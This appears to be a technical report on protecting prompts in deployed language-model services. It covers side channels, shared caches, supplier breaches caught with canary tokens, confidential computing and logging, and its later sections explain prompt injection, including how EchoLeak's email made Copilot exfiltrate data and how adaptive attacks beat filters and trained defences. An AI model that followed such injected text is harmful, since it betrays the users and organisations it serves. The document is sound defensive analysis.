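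Padding helps less when the timing of packets also reveals information about the text. Zhang and colleagues found that padding reduced a classifier's accuracy to about the level of guessing for the GPT services, but only to about 73% for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's models can predict several tokens at once, and they do so more often in some passages than in others, so packet timing carries information about the text even when packet sizes do not. Similarly, Pouryousef and colleagues found that removing packet sizes lowered their classifier's accuracy on prompt categories only from 67.4% to 59.0%.

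Batching weakens both signals because it hides the lengths of individual tokens and leaves fewer intervals to measure. McDonald and Bar Or found that batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested this on. For reasons they could not explain, the attack's score on GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Batching and padding work better together than separately because padding also hides the length of each batch.

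A service can also send fake packets among the real ones. This doesn't slow the answer, but in McDonald and Bar Or's design it doubled or tripled the traffic and reduced the score for GPT-4o mini by only 4.8 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, adding 20% more packets made little difference on average, but adding as many fake packets as real ones reduced topic accuracy to between 12% and 39%.

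Not streaming is the most effective of these measures and one of the easiest to apply. The application waits for the complete answer and sends it in one piece, so the observer sees only its total length and how long it took. The total amount of response traffic still reveals some information. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier identified the prompt category from it alone 37.1% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing. The application can reveal even less by padding every answer to one of a few standard sizes.

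Without streaming, the reader has to wait for the whole response. At 50 milliseconds per token, a letter of 300 tokens takes 15 seconds to appear. The clinic might accept this for letters, which a clinician checks as a whole, and use padded batches for short questions. The payment agent has no reader waiting for each word, so it gains little from streaming. Even without streaming, an observer could still see its sequence of calls to the model.

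Microsoft also advises worried users to connect through a VPN, a service that carries their traffic through an encrypted tunnel. This makes the traffic harder for someone on the same Wi-Fi to observe, but the VPN company can then record the packets.

### What a shared cache reveals

Caching can leak information to someone who never sees the clinic's traffic. The first token of an answer arrives sooner when the inference host can reuse stored work from an earlier prompt that begins with exactly the same text. "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse work from "The quick brown fox jumps", but "A quick brown fox jumps" cannot, because its first word is different.

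If customers share a cache, a fast reply confirms a guess about how another customer's recent prompt began. By itself, the reply reveals no text beyond the guess, but the confirmation may be valuable. For example, a competitor who has a copy of a confidential document may want to know whether somebody has been working on it.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for this leak in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt that began with the first 95% of it. The researchers compared 250 response times for these second prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. They reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, unrelated customers shared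 a cache. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

Gu and colleagues also considered whether an attacker could extract an unknown prompt by guessing one token at a time, but they could not make this work. The time saved by one additional token was too small to detect reliably, and each guess entered the cache, which spoiled any repeat measurement. They do not rule out better attacks, and think extraction may be easier when a prompt follows a known template with a few private details, as in a form that always begins with the patient's name.

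The researchers informed the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

Gateways can reintroduce cache sharing between customers. In November and December 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, three inference hosts that promise each organisation a separate cache. He found no sharing between organisations when he sent requests to the hosts directly. When he went through the gateway OpenRouter, which used its own account with each host, he found sharing between OpenRouter's customers at all three. Every test request from one customer reused cached text from another at Groq, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI.

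Responses from Groq and OpenAI also included the number of reused tokens, so an attacker would not have needed to time them. Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but did not reply after he gave it access. He tested only one model per host and did not try to extract another customer's prompt.

### Keeping caches separate

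A separate cache for each user is the most complete protection that preserves caching. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep most of the speed gained from caching, because different people's prompts rarely share a long beginning. A separate cache for each organisation protects the clinic from strangers but not from its own staff. If some employees handle information that their colleagues should not know, the clinic can register them as a separate organisation.

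A gateway's customer can supply its own key for the inference host, so that the host treats it as a separate customer. This restored separation in all of Fahey's tests, although the customer may lose the gateway's lower prices. Alternatively, the gateway could send the host an identifier for each customer, and the host could divide its cache by identifier. OpenAI's API accepts a similar-looking label, but it only influences which server handles a request, so customers with different labels may still share a cache.

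Deployers can also create the problem themselves. A software company that sells an assistant to twenty clinics and sends all their requests under one key is in the same position as the gateway. The company needs a separate key and cache for each clinic, even if its host separates organisations perfectly.

Some hosts might prefer to keep a shared cache and delay fast replies to match slow ones. Users lose the speed, but the host still saves computing time. The delay is useless if the response reports how many tokens came from the cache. Wang and colleagues also describe research in which the serving engine prioritized requests that matched cached text, so the order of the replies revealed the match. Switching caching off avoids these leaks but loses both the speed and the discount, and a deployer with a properly separated cache has little need to do it.

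### What a deployer can check

A deployer can test its traffic with free packet-recording software and made-up conversations. It should first record the connection between the user's browser and the application, because Zhang and colleagues found defences missing there. If subtracting a constant from each packet size gives the number of characters in the text, there is no effective padding. The deployer can then have the application send the same answer several times. With random padding, the packet sizes should differ each time. It should repeat the test on the connection to the gateway or inference host, and again after changing supplier or updating the web framework, because either can change the stream's format.

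To test the cache, the deployer sends a long random text from one account, sends the same text from a second account that should be separate, and checks the response times and any count of reused tokens. The text is random so that a match can only come from the test. Gu and colleagues' largest tests cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each on the cheap chat models they audited. A handful of attempts is not enough, because sharing may be intermittent. At the 4.8% rate that Fahey measured for OpenAI through the gateway, a deployer who made ten attempts would find nothing about 60% of the time.

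## Leaks from companies that handle prompts and stored conversations

A gateway or an inference host receives every prompt in readable form, so it can learn what a doctor asked without using side channels. The clinic has to rely on each of these companies to keep intruders out, control its own staff and software, and delete what it has promised to delete, but the clinic cannot watch them do any of this. In November 2026, however, the security company Dragos published an experiment that tested such companies from outside.

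### The Dragos study

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports on about two million prompts that his team at Dragos sent to widely used AI services between July and November, each with its own canary tokens. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists the tokens as web links, passwords, server names and keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The AWS keys worked, but the accounts they opened were empty. The team then waited to see whether anyone would open the links or try the keys.

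Attackers had broken into at least three inference hosts, the first in mid-July, and none of the three knew until a team of researchers told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach. During a few short periods in late October, the attacker took every request that the team sent to one host, and with them a couple of hundred AWS keys. The host had rejected some of these requests on arrival, before they reached a model, so the attacker must have been copying traffic at the point where it entered the host's systems. In some cases the attacker tried the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more passwords and tried to add new users to keep access. The same attacker seems to have been inside two of the hosts at once, since one rented server used secrets from both.

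Other people read the prompts without breaking in. One online marketplace sends each customer's request to the seller offering the model at the lowest price. Some sellers listed models at low prices and logged the requests they received. They appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into a login for a remote server. The same machine later tested an AWS key that the team had sent through a different gateway. That gateway had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. Its operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

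A Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the marking gave no visible protection. The lab also opened links from prompts that the team had sent to American hosts reselling its models. Twenty-four days after the team sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The published study does not name the lab, but according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), Reuters reported that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax.

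Dragos sells security products and gains business when organisations worry about their suppliers, but several companies that lose business from such worries have since confirmed parts of its account. The figure of two million is easier to misread, because it is the number of test prompts, not leaks. The attackers almost certainly also copied real customers' prompts, which passed through the same three hosts as the team's, but nobody outside the hosts can say how many.

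### What a canary token proves

If a secret exists in only one prompt, anyone who uses it must have obtained it from that prompt or from a copy. Its use is therefore strong evidence of a leak, and the deployer can gather this evidence without access to the supplier's systems. It doesn't identify who read the prompt, though. A prompt may pass through a gateway, a reseller and a host, and any of them could have leaked it. Moore's team could trace the October thefts because it had sent each key in a single request to one host.

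The delay before a secret is used can also indicate where it was copied from. A thief who tries a key within an hour may have copied it from live traffic or a log. The link that surfaced on Feishu after 24 days must have come from a stored copy.

Silence proves much less. A thief who wants medical histories may never try a cloud key, and a careful one may recognise the bait. An honest host and a host with a patient intruder look the same until the intruder acts. The number and timing of the tests matter as well. Suppose an intruder copies one request in a hundred and tries every secret in it. The chance that at least one of *n* canary tokens is used is

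1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 tokens and about 95% for 300. Even 300 would have found nothing in the largest breach if the deployer had sent them all on a quiet day, because the attacker took the team's requests only during a few short periods.

A deployer can repeat the experiment on a small scale. It plants a different token on each route it uses, such as the direct connection to a host and the one through a gateway, so that any token someone uses can be traced to one route. It should send the tokens to a model without web access, since a model that can browse may open a link just to answer the question. Any keys should belong to an empty account with no permissions. The clinic could also invent a patient whose contact number is a phone line it monitors, which might attract a thief who ignores cloud keys.

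### How the companies responded

Three days after Dragos published the study, the gateway OpenRouter announced that it had removed three inference hosts and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which hosts offer particular models). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that researchers had flagged some of these and that the company removed others as a precaution. OpenRouter notified all potentially affected customers and found no sign of a breach of its own systems. It is adapting Moore's method to test hosts continually and will also check whether they forward requests to third parties.

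This is a substantial response, but customers still lack some facts they need. OpenRouter has not named the three hosts, and as Cornelißen points out, neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether these are the three the attackers broke into. Customers who received no notification have to trust that OpenRouter's list of affected customers is complete.

Cornelißen summarises incidents that three companies disclosed about themselves. Together AI had stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July. Its AI coding agent then published a credential that gave access to the private store, and an outsider downloaded the samples. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, adds that Together had collected the samples with authorisation, for routine software testing, and that they included five fake credentials planted by security researchers. At Phala,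 an attacker took over a server and, between 21 October and 8 November, could read requests as the server processed them. Because of a routing fault, Novita sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself, which may have read or stored them. Novita's customers had not expected MiniMax to receive their requests.

MiniMax replied on 24 November. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), it explained that a security monitoring system had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests were marked zero data retention. MiniMax has disabled the system on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

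The explanation is plausible for the automatic link openings, since security software often checks links for malicious pages. It could also explain how the full link reached Feishu. The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt, but a log of links would have been enough. The explanation does not cover why a link from a security log appeared in a workplace chat, or who later tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts. MiniMax did not comment on either point, according to The News International. Atlas Cloud, a reseller, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of its models as exposed.

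### Leaks of stored conversations

A deployer's conversations can also leak from a company that its supplier relies on. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, runs some of its AI features on the inference host Fireworks AI. In November 2026, attackers who had broken into Fireworks obtained AI chats from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the incident as the second that Fireworks had disclosed. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that most of the chats could not be linked to a particular customer. This lowers the risk to Notion's users but does not remove it, because people often identify themselves in what they write.

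302.ai, which resells access to many models, left a database open on the internet without protection, so no attack was needed to expose its contents. The leak was reported in October, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, mentions embarrassing chat records among the files. One conversation can produce several files and one customer can produce thousands, so the total of 18 million is not a count of conversations or people.

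For comparison, Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* describes an attack that changed the service itself. The intruder replaced a model on the company's inference service with a copy whose makers had removed most of its refusals. On one set of 100 harmful requests, the original refused 98 and the copy refused one. The company found no evidence that the intruder had recorded prompts or answers.

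| Incident | Who acted | What they altered | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at three hosts | Outsiders | The hosts' systems, but no known change to prompts or answers | Active break-in, then passive reading |
| Marketplace sellers | Sellers who handled the requests | Nothing | Passive, by insiders |
| MiniMax's link collection | The model provider's own security software | Nothing in the prompts | Passive, by an insider |
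| Together AI | A coding agent by mistake, then an outsider | No known change | Accidental exposure, then an active login |
| Novita | Nobody deliberately | The route of the requests | Accidental exposure |
| Notion chats at Fireworks AI | Outsiders | No known change to the chats | Active break-in, then passive reading |
| 302.ai | 302.ai by mistake | Nothing | Accidental exposure |
| Prime Intellect | An outsider | The model | Active |

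Several of these incidents began with an active attack on a supplier. The supplier had a chance to notice the intruder, but its customers saw the same answers as before. For them the threat was passive, so they had to prevent the harm in advance. The marketplace threat was also partly active. The Hacker News mentions one seller that secretly added about 1,000 tokens to every prompt, which changes the service's input.

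### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention does not limit what an intruder can read while the supplier is processing a request. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes Moore: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." In two of the three breaches that Dragos found, the stolen data included requests marked zero data retention.

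Moore is right about live traffic, but the setting still matters for earlier prompts. Suppose the clinic sends 500 prompts a day to a host that keeps them for 30 days, so the host holds 15,000 at any time. An intruder who copies the store and three days of new traffic gets 16,500 prompts. If the host really keeps nothing, the intruder gets 1,500, or 91% fewer. The benefit shrinks the longer the intruder stays. Over 90 days, the intruder would get 60,000 prompts with storage and 45,000 without, a reduction of only 25%. Deletion helps most against breaches that expose stored material, as those at Together AI and 302.ai did.

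The promise also binds only the company that makes it. A gateway may honour the setting and then pass the prompt to a host that does not. Customers could have chosen Novita for its retention policy and still had their prompts sent to another company. Even if a supplier deletes prompts from its main storage, a security system may copy parts of them elsewhere, as MiniMax's case shows.

Deployers sometimes choose the wrong privacy setting. On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes hosts that train models on customers' data, but not hosts that only store it. A separate option restricts requests to endpoints with zero-retention status, and another excludes hosts that may store data, which OpenRouter allows by default. After changing a setting, the deployer should check that its requests go to different hosts.

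### Reducing what suppliers receive and keep

The surest way to keep text from leaking at a supplier is not to send it. This requires trust only in the deployer's own application. If a doctor asks about penicillin, the clinic's application can send the allergy list and the relevant letters and leave out the patient's address, insurance number and psychiatric history. But it might also leave out something the model needs. If a reaction to penicillin appears only in an old surgical note that isn't sent, the answer would be wrong and could hurt the patient. The clinic should therefore test its selection on real questions before leaving out much of the record.

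Some governments apply this rule to whole categories of information. Taiwan's Executive Yuan bars its own and its agencies' staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information. It does allow closed models on their own premises, depending on a document's classification, once the agency has confirmed that the environment is secure. Hong Kong's guide of July 2026 tells government staff not to enter classified or personal data into external or public AI platforms. A clinic that adopted such a rule for a rented model would have to give up most of what its assistant does.

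A company can still remove secrets from prompts before sending them. In *Dragos Canary Study*, McDaniel (2026) argues that companies should stop secrets on the employee's laptop, before they reach any model. His employer, GitGuardian, sells software that finds secrets, but the argument doesn't depend on its product, because access keys often follow a fixed pattern that a simple program can recognise. The payment agent's model never needs the accounting system's password, because the application can store the password and use it when carrying out a tool call.

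Personal details are harder to find. The application might replace "Maria Keller, born 4 May 1961" with "Patient 1, aged 65", then restore the name when the draft letter returns. If the detector catches 99% of names and each of the clinic's 500 daily prompts contains one, five names still get through each day. A sentence such as "she fell from the roof of St Mark's during the fire" may identify a patient without naming her. The deployer has to trust its detector, and should still treat the remaining text as medical information.

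Using fewer suppliers also means the deployer has to trust fewer companies. Dragos recommends buying directly from the company running the service where possible, choosing hosts individually when using a gateway, and avoiding reseller marketplaces. Buying directly still carries some risk. The Hacker News reports that one large American provider was still opening a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

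A deployer that relies on a contract has to trust the supplier to keep to it and trust itself to detect a breach. A useful contract for the clinic would name every company that may receive a prompt and define "retention" to include security logs, test samples and backups. The Together AI leak shows why that definition matters. The company was authorised to collect the samples, so a customer who checked only whether sampling was permitted would have found nothing wrong. The contract should also set a deadline for reporting breaches and permit tests with canary tokens. A contract can lead to compensation or justify leaving the supplier quickly, but it can't recover a stolen medical history.

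| Safeguard | What the deployer has to trust | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sending less | Its own selection of text | Everything it sends |
| Removing secrets first | Its own detector | Missed secrets and identifying details |
| Short or zero retention | The supplier's deletion, at every company on the route | Live traffic |
| Contract | The supplier's conduct, and courts afterwards | Everything, if the supplier fails |
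| Canary checks | That a thief will use the bait | Anything a quiet reader takes |
| Running the model itself | Its own staff, software and any cloud company | Its own logs and server |
| Confidential computing | The chip maker and the code inside the protected memory | Data that a fault in that code exposes |

A deployer that runs the model itself can use free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp on its own computers, although Ollama also has a cloud mode that runs the model elsewhere. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists, an NVIDIA DGX Spark, costs $6,950. The larger cost is usually staff to install updates, restrict access and watch for intruders, which the host used to do. Dragos concludes that for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work. The clinic might use a small model on its own machine to remove names, then send the remaining text to a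 stronger rented model.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is a way to use somebody else's computer without letting its operator read the data. The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine. Intel and AMD make processors with this feature, and NVIDIA has a confidential mode for the graphics processors that run most models.

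The customer also needs to know that the protection is on and which program is inside. Remote attestation is the procedure for checking this over a network. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes its main elements. In outline, it works like this:

1. The host publishes the source code of its software. Anyone can build the program from it and calculate its fingerprint, a short number that changes if even one character of the program changes.
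2. When the server starts, the processor calculates the fingerprint of the program that it is actually loading into protected memory.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key inside the protected memory and gives out the public one.
4. The processor signs a certificate that contains the fingerprint and the public key. It does so with a signing key that traces back to the chip maker.
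5. The clinic's application checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the published one, and confirms that nobody has switched on a debugging mode. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
6. The application encrypts its prompt with the public key. A gateway can pass the prompt on but cannot read it. The program decrypts it inside the protected memory, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the application.

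The deployer can inspect the code that would retain the data, so it no longer has to rely on the host's promise about retention. Instead, it has to trust the chip maker, the people who examined the code, and its own application to perform the checks. The program could still have faults, because the certificate only confirms which program is running.

In 2026, Phala, NEAR AI and Venice offer models in this form, and the browser company Brave runs its assistant Leo on NEAR AI's service. OpenAI announced in November that it was testing private inference, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published designs. The market is still small. Miller estimates that hosts built around this technology handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter processes each day.

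The November incidents show how such a service can fail even when the hardware works as designed. Phala sells only confidential inference, but Miller found that the server the attacker took over was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The attacker also had to get through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected memory. Miller concludes that the protection should have stopped the attack if it had been used properly.

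At NEAR AI, the protection was on, and the company ran SGLang, an open-source serving engine, inside the protected memory. One of SGLang's administrative functions can turn the data it receives into running code, and NEAR AI had not set the password for it. A second fault, in the company's own proxy (the program that receives outside requests), let the attacker reach that function. NEAR AI (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the attacker could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. Another company, teemoon, had been reviewing NEAR AI's published software since July and noted the missing password in August, but missed the two faults that made the password matter. Publishing code lets outsiders look for such problems but does not guarantee that they will recognise them.

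Venice's weakness was in the last step of the procedure. The key for encrypting the answer travels in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's own server rewrites, so someone who controlled the server could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed this. A deployer should ask who checks the certificate and who supplies the key for the answer, because if a gateway does both, the deployer is again trusting the gateway.

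Physical access creates a further problem. In 2025, university researchers published attacks, including WireTap and TEE.fail, in which they connected a device between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered signing keys, which an attacker can use to produce false certificates that pass the customer's checks. These methods are of little use to a distant hacker because they require handling the machine. But a dishonest host or a data centre technician has that access, and the main purpose of confidential computing is to keep data from the operator. Customers therefore still have to place some trust in the host, and the technology works best in a building where the host controls and records who touches the machines.

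### Logging enough to investigate a breach

The advice to delete prompts conflicts with the need to detect attacks. Without a record of requests, the clinic can't see that a former employee's account has opened 400 patients' files in one night. After a breach, it can't tell which patients it has to inform. But the records are also worth stealing. NEAR AI found that two of its customers had keys exposed in logs, and MiniMax's security log caused a leak.

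A deployer can avoid much of this conflict by storing events separately from text. An event record for the clinic might contain the time, the member of staff, the patient number, the model and host used, the size of the prompt and any tool the model called, but not the question, the notes or the answer. This is enough to reveal the 400 opened files and to list the patients whose notes went to a given host in a given week. For the payment agent, the record should also include the invoice number, the account it paid and the source of the account number, so that an investigator can trace a payment without reading every prompt.

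Event records need to last longer than the full text of conversations. The earliest breach in the Dragos study began in mid-July, and the host did not learn of it until the researchers made contact. Logs deleted after 30 days would not have shown who was affected at the start. The clinic might keep event records for a year and full text for a week, unless a conversation triggers an alarm or the law requires it to keep more. It can check requests for known signs of attack as they pass through, then save the text only of those that look suspicious. The clinic has to accept that attacks nobody recognises within the week will be harder to reconstruct.

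An investigator may also need to know whether a particular secret or document passed through the service. The application can store a fingerprint of each document instead of its text and later compare it with the fingerprint of a leaked file. An ordinary fingerprint is unsafe for short items. If patient numbers have seven digits, for example, a thief can calculate the fingerprints of all ten million and look up the matches. The application should mix a secret key into the calculation and keep it on a different system from the log.

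The text that remains needs stronger protection than most organisations give to debugging files. The application should remove passwords and keys before it writes to the log. The clinic can encrypt the log with a key that its developers do not hold, require two people to approve access, and record each time someone opens it. Security software that reads the log should not automatically open the links in it, since opening some links signs a person in or confirms an action. A canary token in the log may alert the clinic to a thief who gets past these protections.

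## Attacks through the text a model reads

The clinic's assistant reads letters from other hospitals, and the payment agent reads whatever arrives in its mailbox. Anyone who can write one of these texts can use prompt injection to try to change what the service does, without a password and without breaking into a gateway or an inference host.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

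The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Willison (2025), the software developer who chose the name, explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that both problems arise when a program joins trusted text with untrusted text.

Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname, and its program pastes whatever the customer types into a command. A customer who types a surname followed by a second command may get the database to run that too, and perhaps to return every customer's details. Programmers can prevent this completely by using a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so nothing in the blank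 can act as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, and markers and training only make an injection less likely to work. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. This is a judgement about current models, and a future design might separate instructions from data.

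He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who has less. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that an injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the organisation cannot accept that risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

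### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the user's own message contains the hostile instructions, as when the customer talked the car dealer's chatbot into a $1 sale. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect injection as an attack in which someone puts the instructions in outside content that the model processes while doing a task. David C describes a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant has no access to the recruiter's system, and the victim is the recruiter, who is the model's user.

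Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its provider trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish it from prompt injection by whom the attacker works against. In jailbreaking, the user works against the model's designer, usually to obtain content that could harm the public. In prompt injection, the attacker works against the user, for example by having the user's files sent to a stranger. Direct injection fits this distinction poorly because the attacker is the user, working against the deployer.

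The same wording may serve more than one of these purposes, but a deployer has to respond to each differently. If a visitor jailbreaks the museum's guide, the museum can block the visitor. The author of a hostile letter to the clinic has no account to block, and the harm falls on a patient who never used the assistant.

### EchoLeak and the boundaries that failed

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails, files and chats. The flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711, allowed an outsider to extract confidential information by sending an employee one email, even if the employee never opened it or clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and knew of no customer who had been attacked.

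The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question to which it seemed relevant. Copilot then retrieved the stranger's email and put it in the prompt next to internal documents. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions didn't catch it because the email read like advice to a human colleague. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote confidential information from the prompt into a web address in its answer.

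Two more controls should have made that address harmless. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites, but it did not recognise every way of writing one. The employee's browser loaded images only from approved sites, but an approved Microsoft service would contact other sites on request. When the answer appeared, the browser tried to load an image from the address, which sent the information to the attacker.

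The filter and the model failed at interpreting language, for which no exact rule is available. The last two controls were ordinary software, where exact rules could have worked. If the page had loaded no images, the model would still have written the secret into its answer, but only the employee could have seen it.

### Defences that try to resist hostile text

Many defences aim to stop the model from following injected text. A deployer can mark outside text, repeat the user's request after it, or install a filter, usually a small model trained to spot attacks. A model provider can train the main model on examples of attacks. Developers of these defences have mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks, and have often reported that almost none succeeded.

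Nasr and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers, who see what fails and change their approach. Some of the attackers were programs, and others were among the more than 500 people who entered a public contest. These are the results for the automated attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Aimed at | Success of adaptive attacks |
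|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted and outside text differently | Injection | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Injection | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording found by automated search | Jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | 100% |
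| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Injection | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

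MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of fixed attacks, and the success rate of such attacks against the two prompting methods was as low as 1%. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, an earlier study by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, bypassed eight defences with a success rate above 50%.

The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues did not test them all the same way. They also gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, when testing filters, access to the filter's confidence score. A stranger who emails invoices to the payment agent would not see that score or get as many tries. The researchers still consider filters useful against careless attackers.

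*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less information. The attack program learned only whether its attempts had worked, and it had six rounds to improve each attack. Against an agent built on GPT-4o mini, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 0% to 28.0% with the PIGuard filter in place, and from 12.6% to 33.4% with another filter, DataFilter. The results depended heavily on the underlying model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. On Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a filter's near-perfect score there is almost no evidence that the filter works.

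PIGuard and Protect AI also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because the filters removed harmless text the agents needed. An office will probably switch off a filter that prevents half its work from getting done.

Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often when the user left the most to the agent. With PIGuard in place, 17.3% of attacks succeeded when the user's request specified the action and its details ("change my address to..."), and 54.2% succeeded when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked. In the second case, the attacker's text does not need to override the user's request. It can look like another task in the document, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands has nothing to detect.

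Prompt injection still works against newer models, partly because attackers can use them too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested increasingly capable attacker models, up to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and found that the defending models became less resistant as the attacker improved. For agents that operate web pages, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found that adaptive attacks had an average success rate of about 92% across the defences it tested. Against one defence, SnapGuard, the success rate on one type of agent rose from 15.9% with fixed attacks to 80.6% with adaptive ones.

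### What a clean test result can establish

A filter that stops 99% of attacks sounds strong, but Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. Suppose an attacker sends the payment agent 500 hostile emails, each with an independent 1% chance of success. By the same formula as for canary tokens, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99%. On average, five would succeed.

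Now suppose the company tests its agent with 300 attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Even after a perfect score in 300 tests, the true rate could therefore still be about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. At a 1% rate, a breach is almost certain over 500 attempts. The company would need about 29,000 tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that 500 attempts have at most a 5% chance of causing a breach.

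Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. They are not independent if the attacker sends the same email 500 times and the model always responds to it in the same way. Either all the copies work or none do, so the chance of a breach stays near 1%. Repeating the same test is uninformative for the same reason. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports no successes in one set of 141 attacks, but the set consisted of 47 combinations of task and attack, each run three times. The researchers therefore calculated their margin of error from 47 cases and concluded that the true rate of resistance could be as low as 92.4%.

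The assumption does not hold for an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failed attempt what to change. The tenth attempt may have a much better chance than the first, and the attacker may not need 500. The error in the company's test is worse, because its upper bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the 300, and an attacker can write one that is not on any list. PIGuard's 0% against fixed attacks was an accurate measurement, but more tests of the same kind would have lowered the bound without changing the 28.0% that adaptive attacks achieved.

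A deployer learns more by having people or programs that fully know its defences try to break its own service. If they fail, the deployer can report how hard they tried, but it cannot turn this into a probability that an attack will succeed. Nasr and colleagues say that, at best, a test fails to prove that a defence is broken.

Deployers can also look for signs that an attacker is adapting. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. Logging helps less against an attacker who has practised on an imitation of the service.

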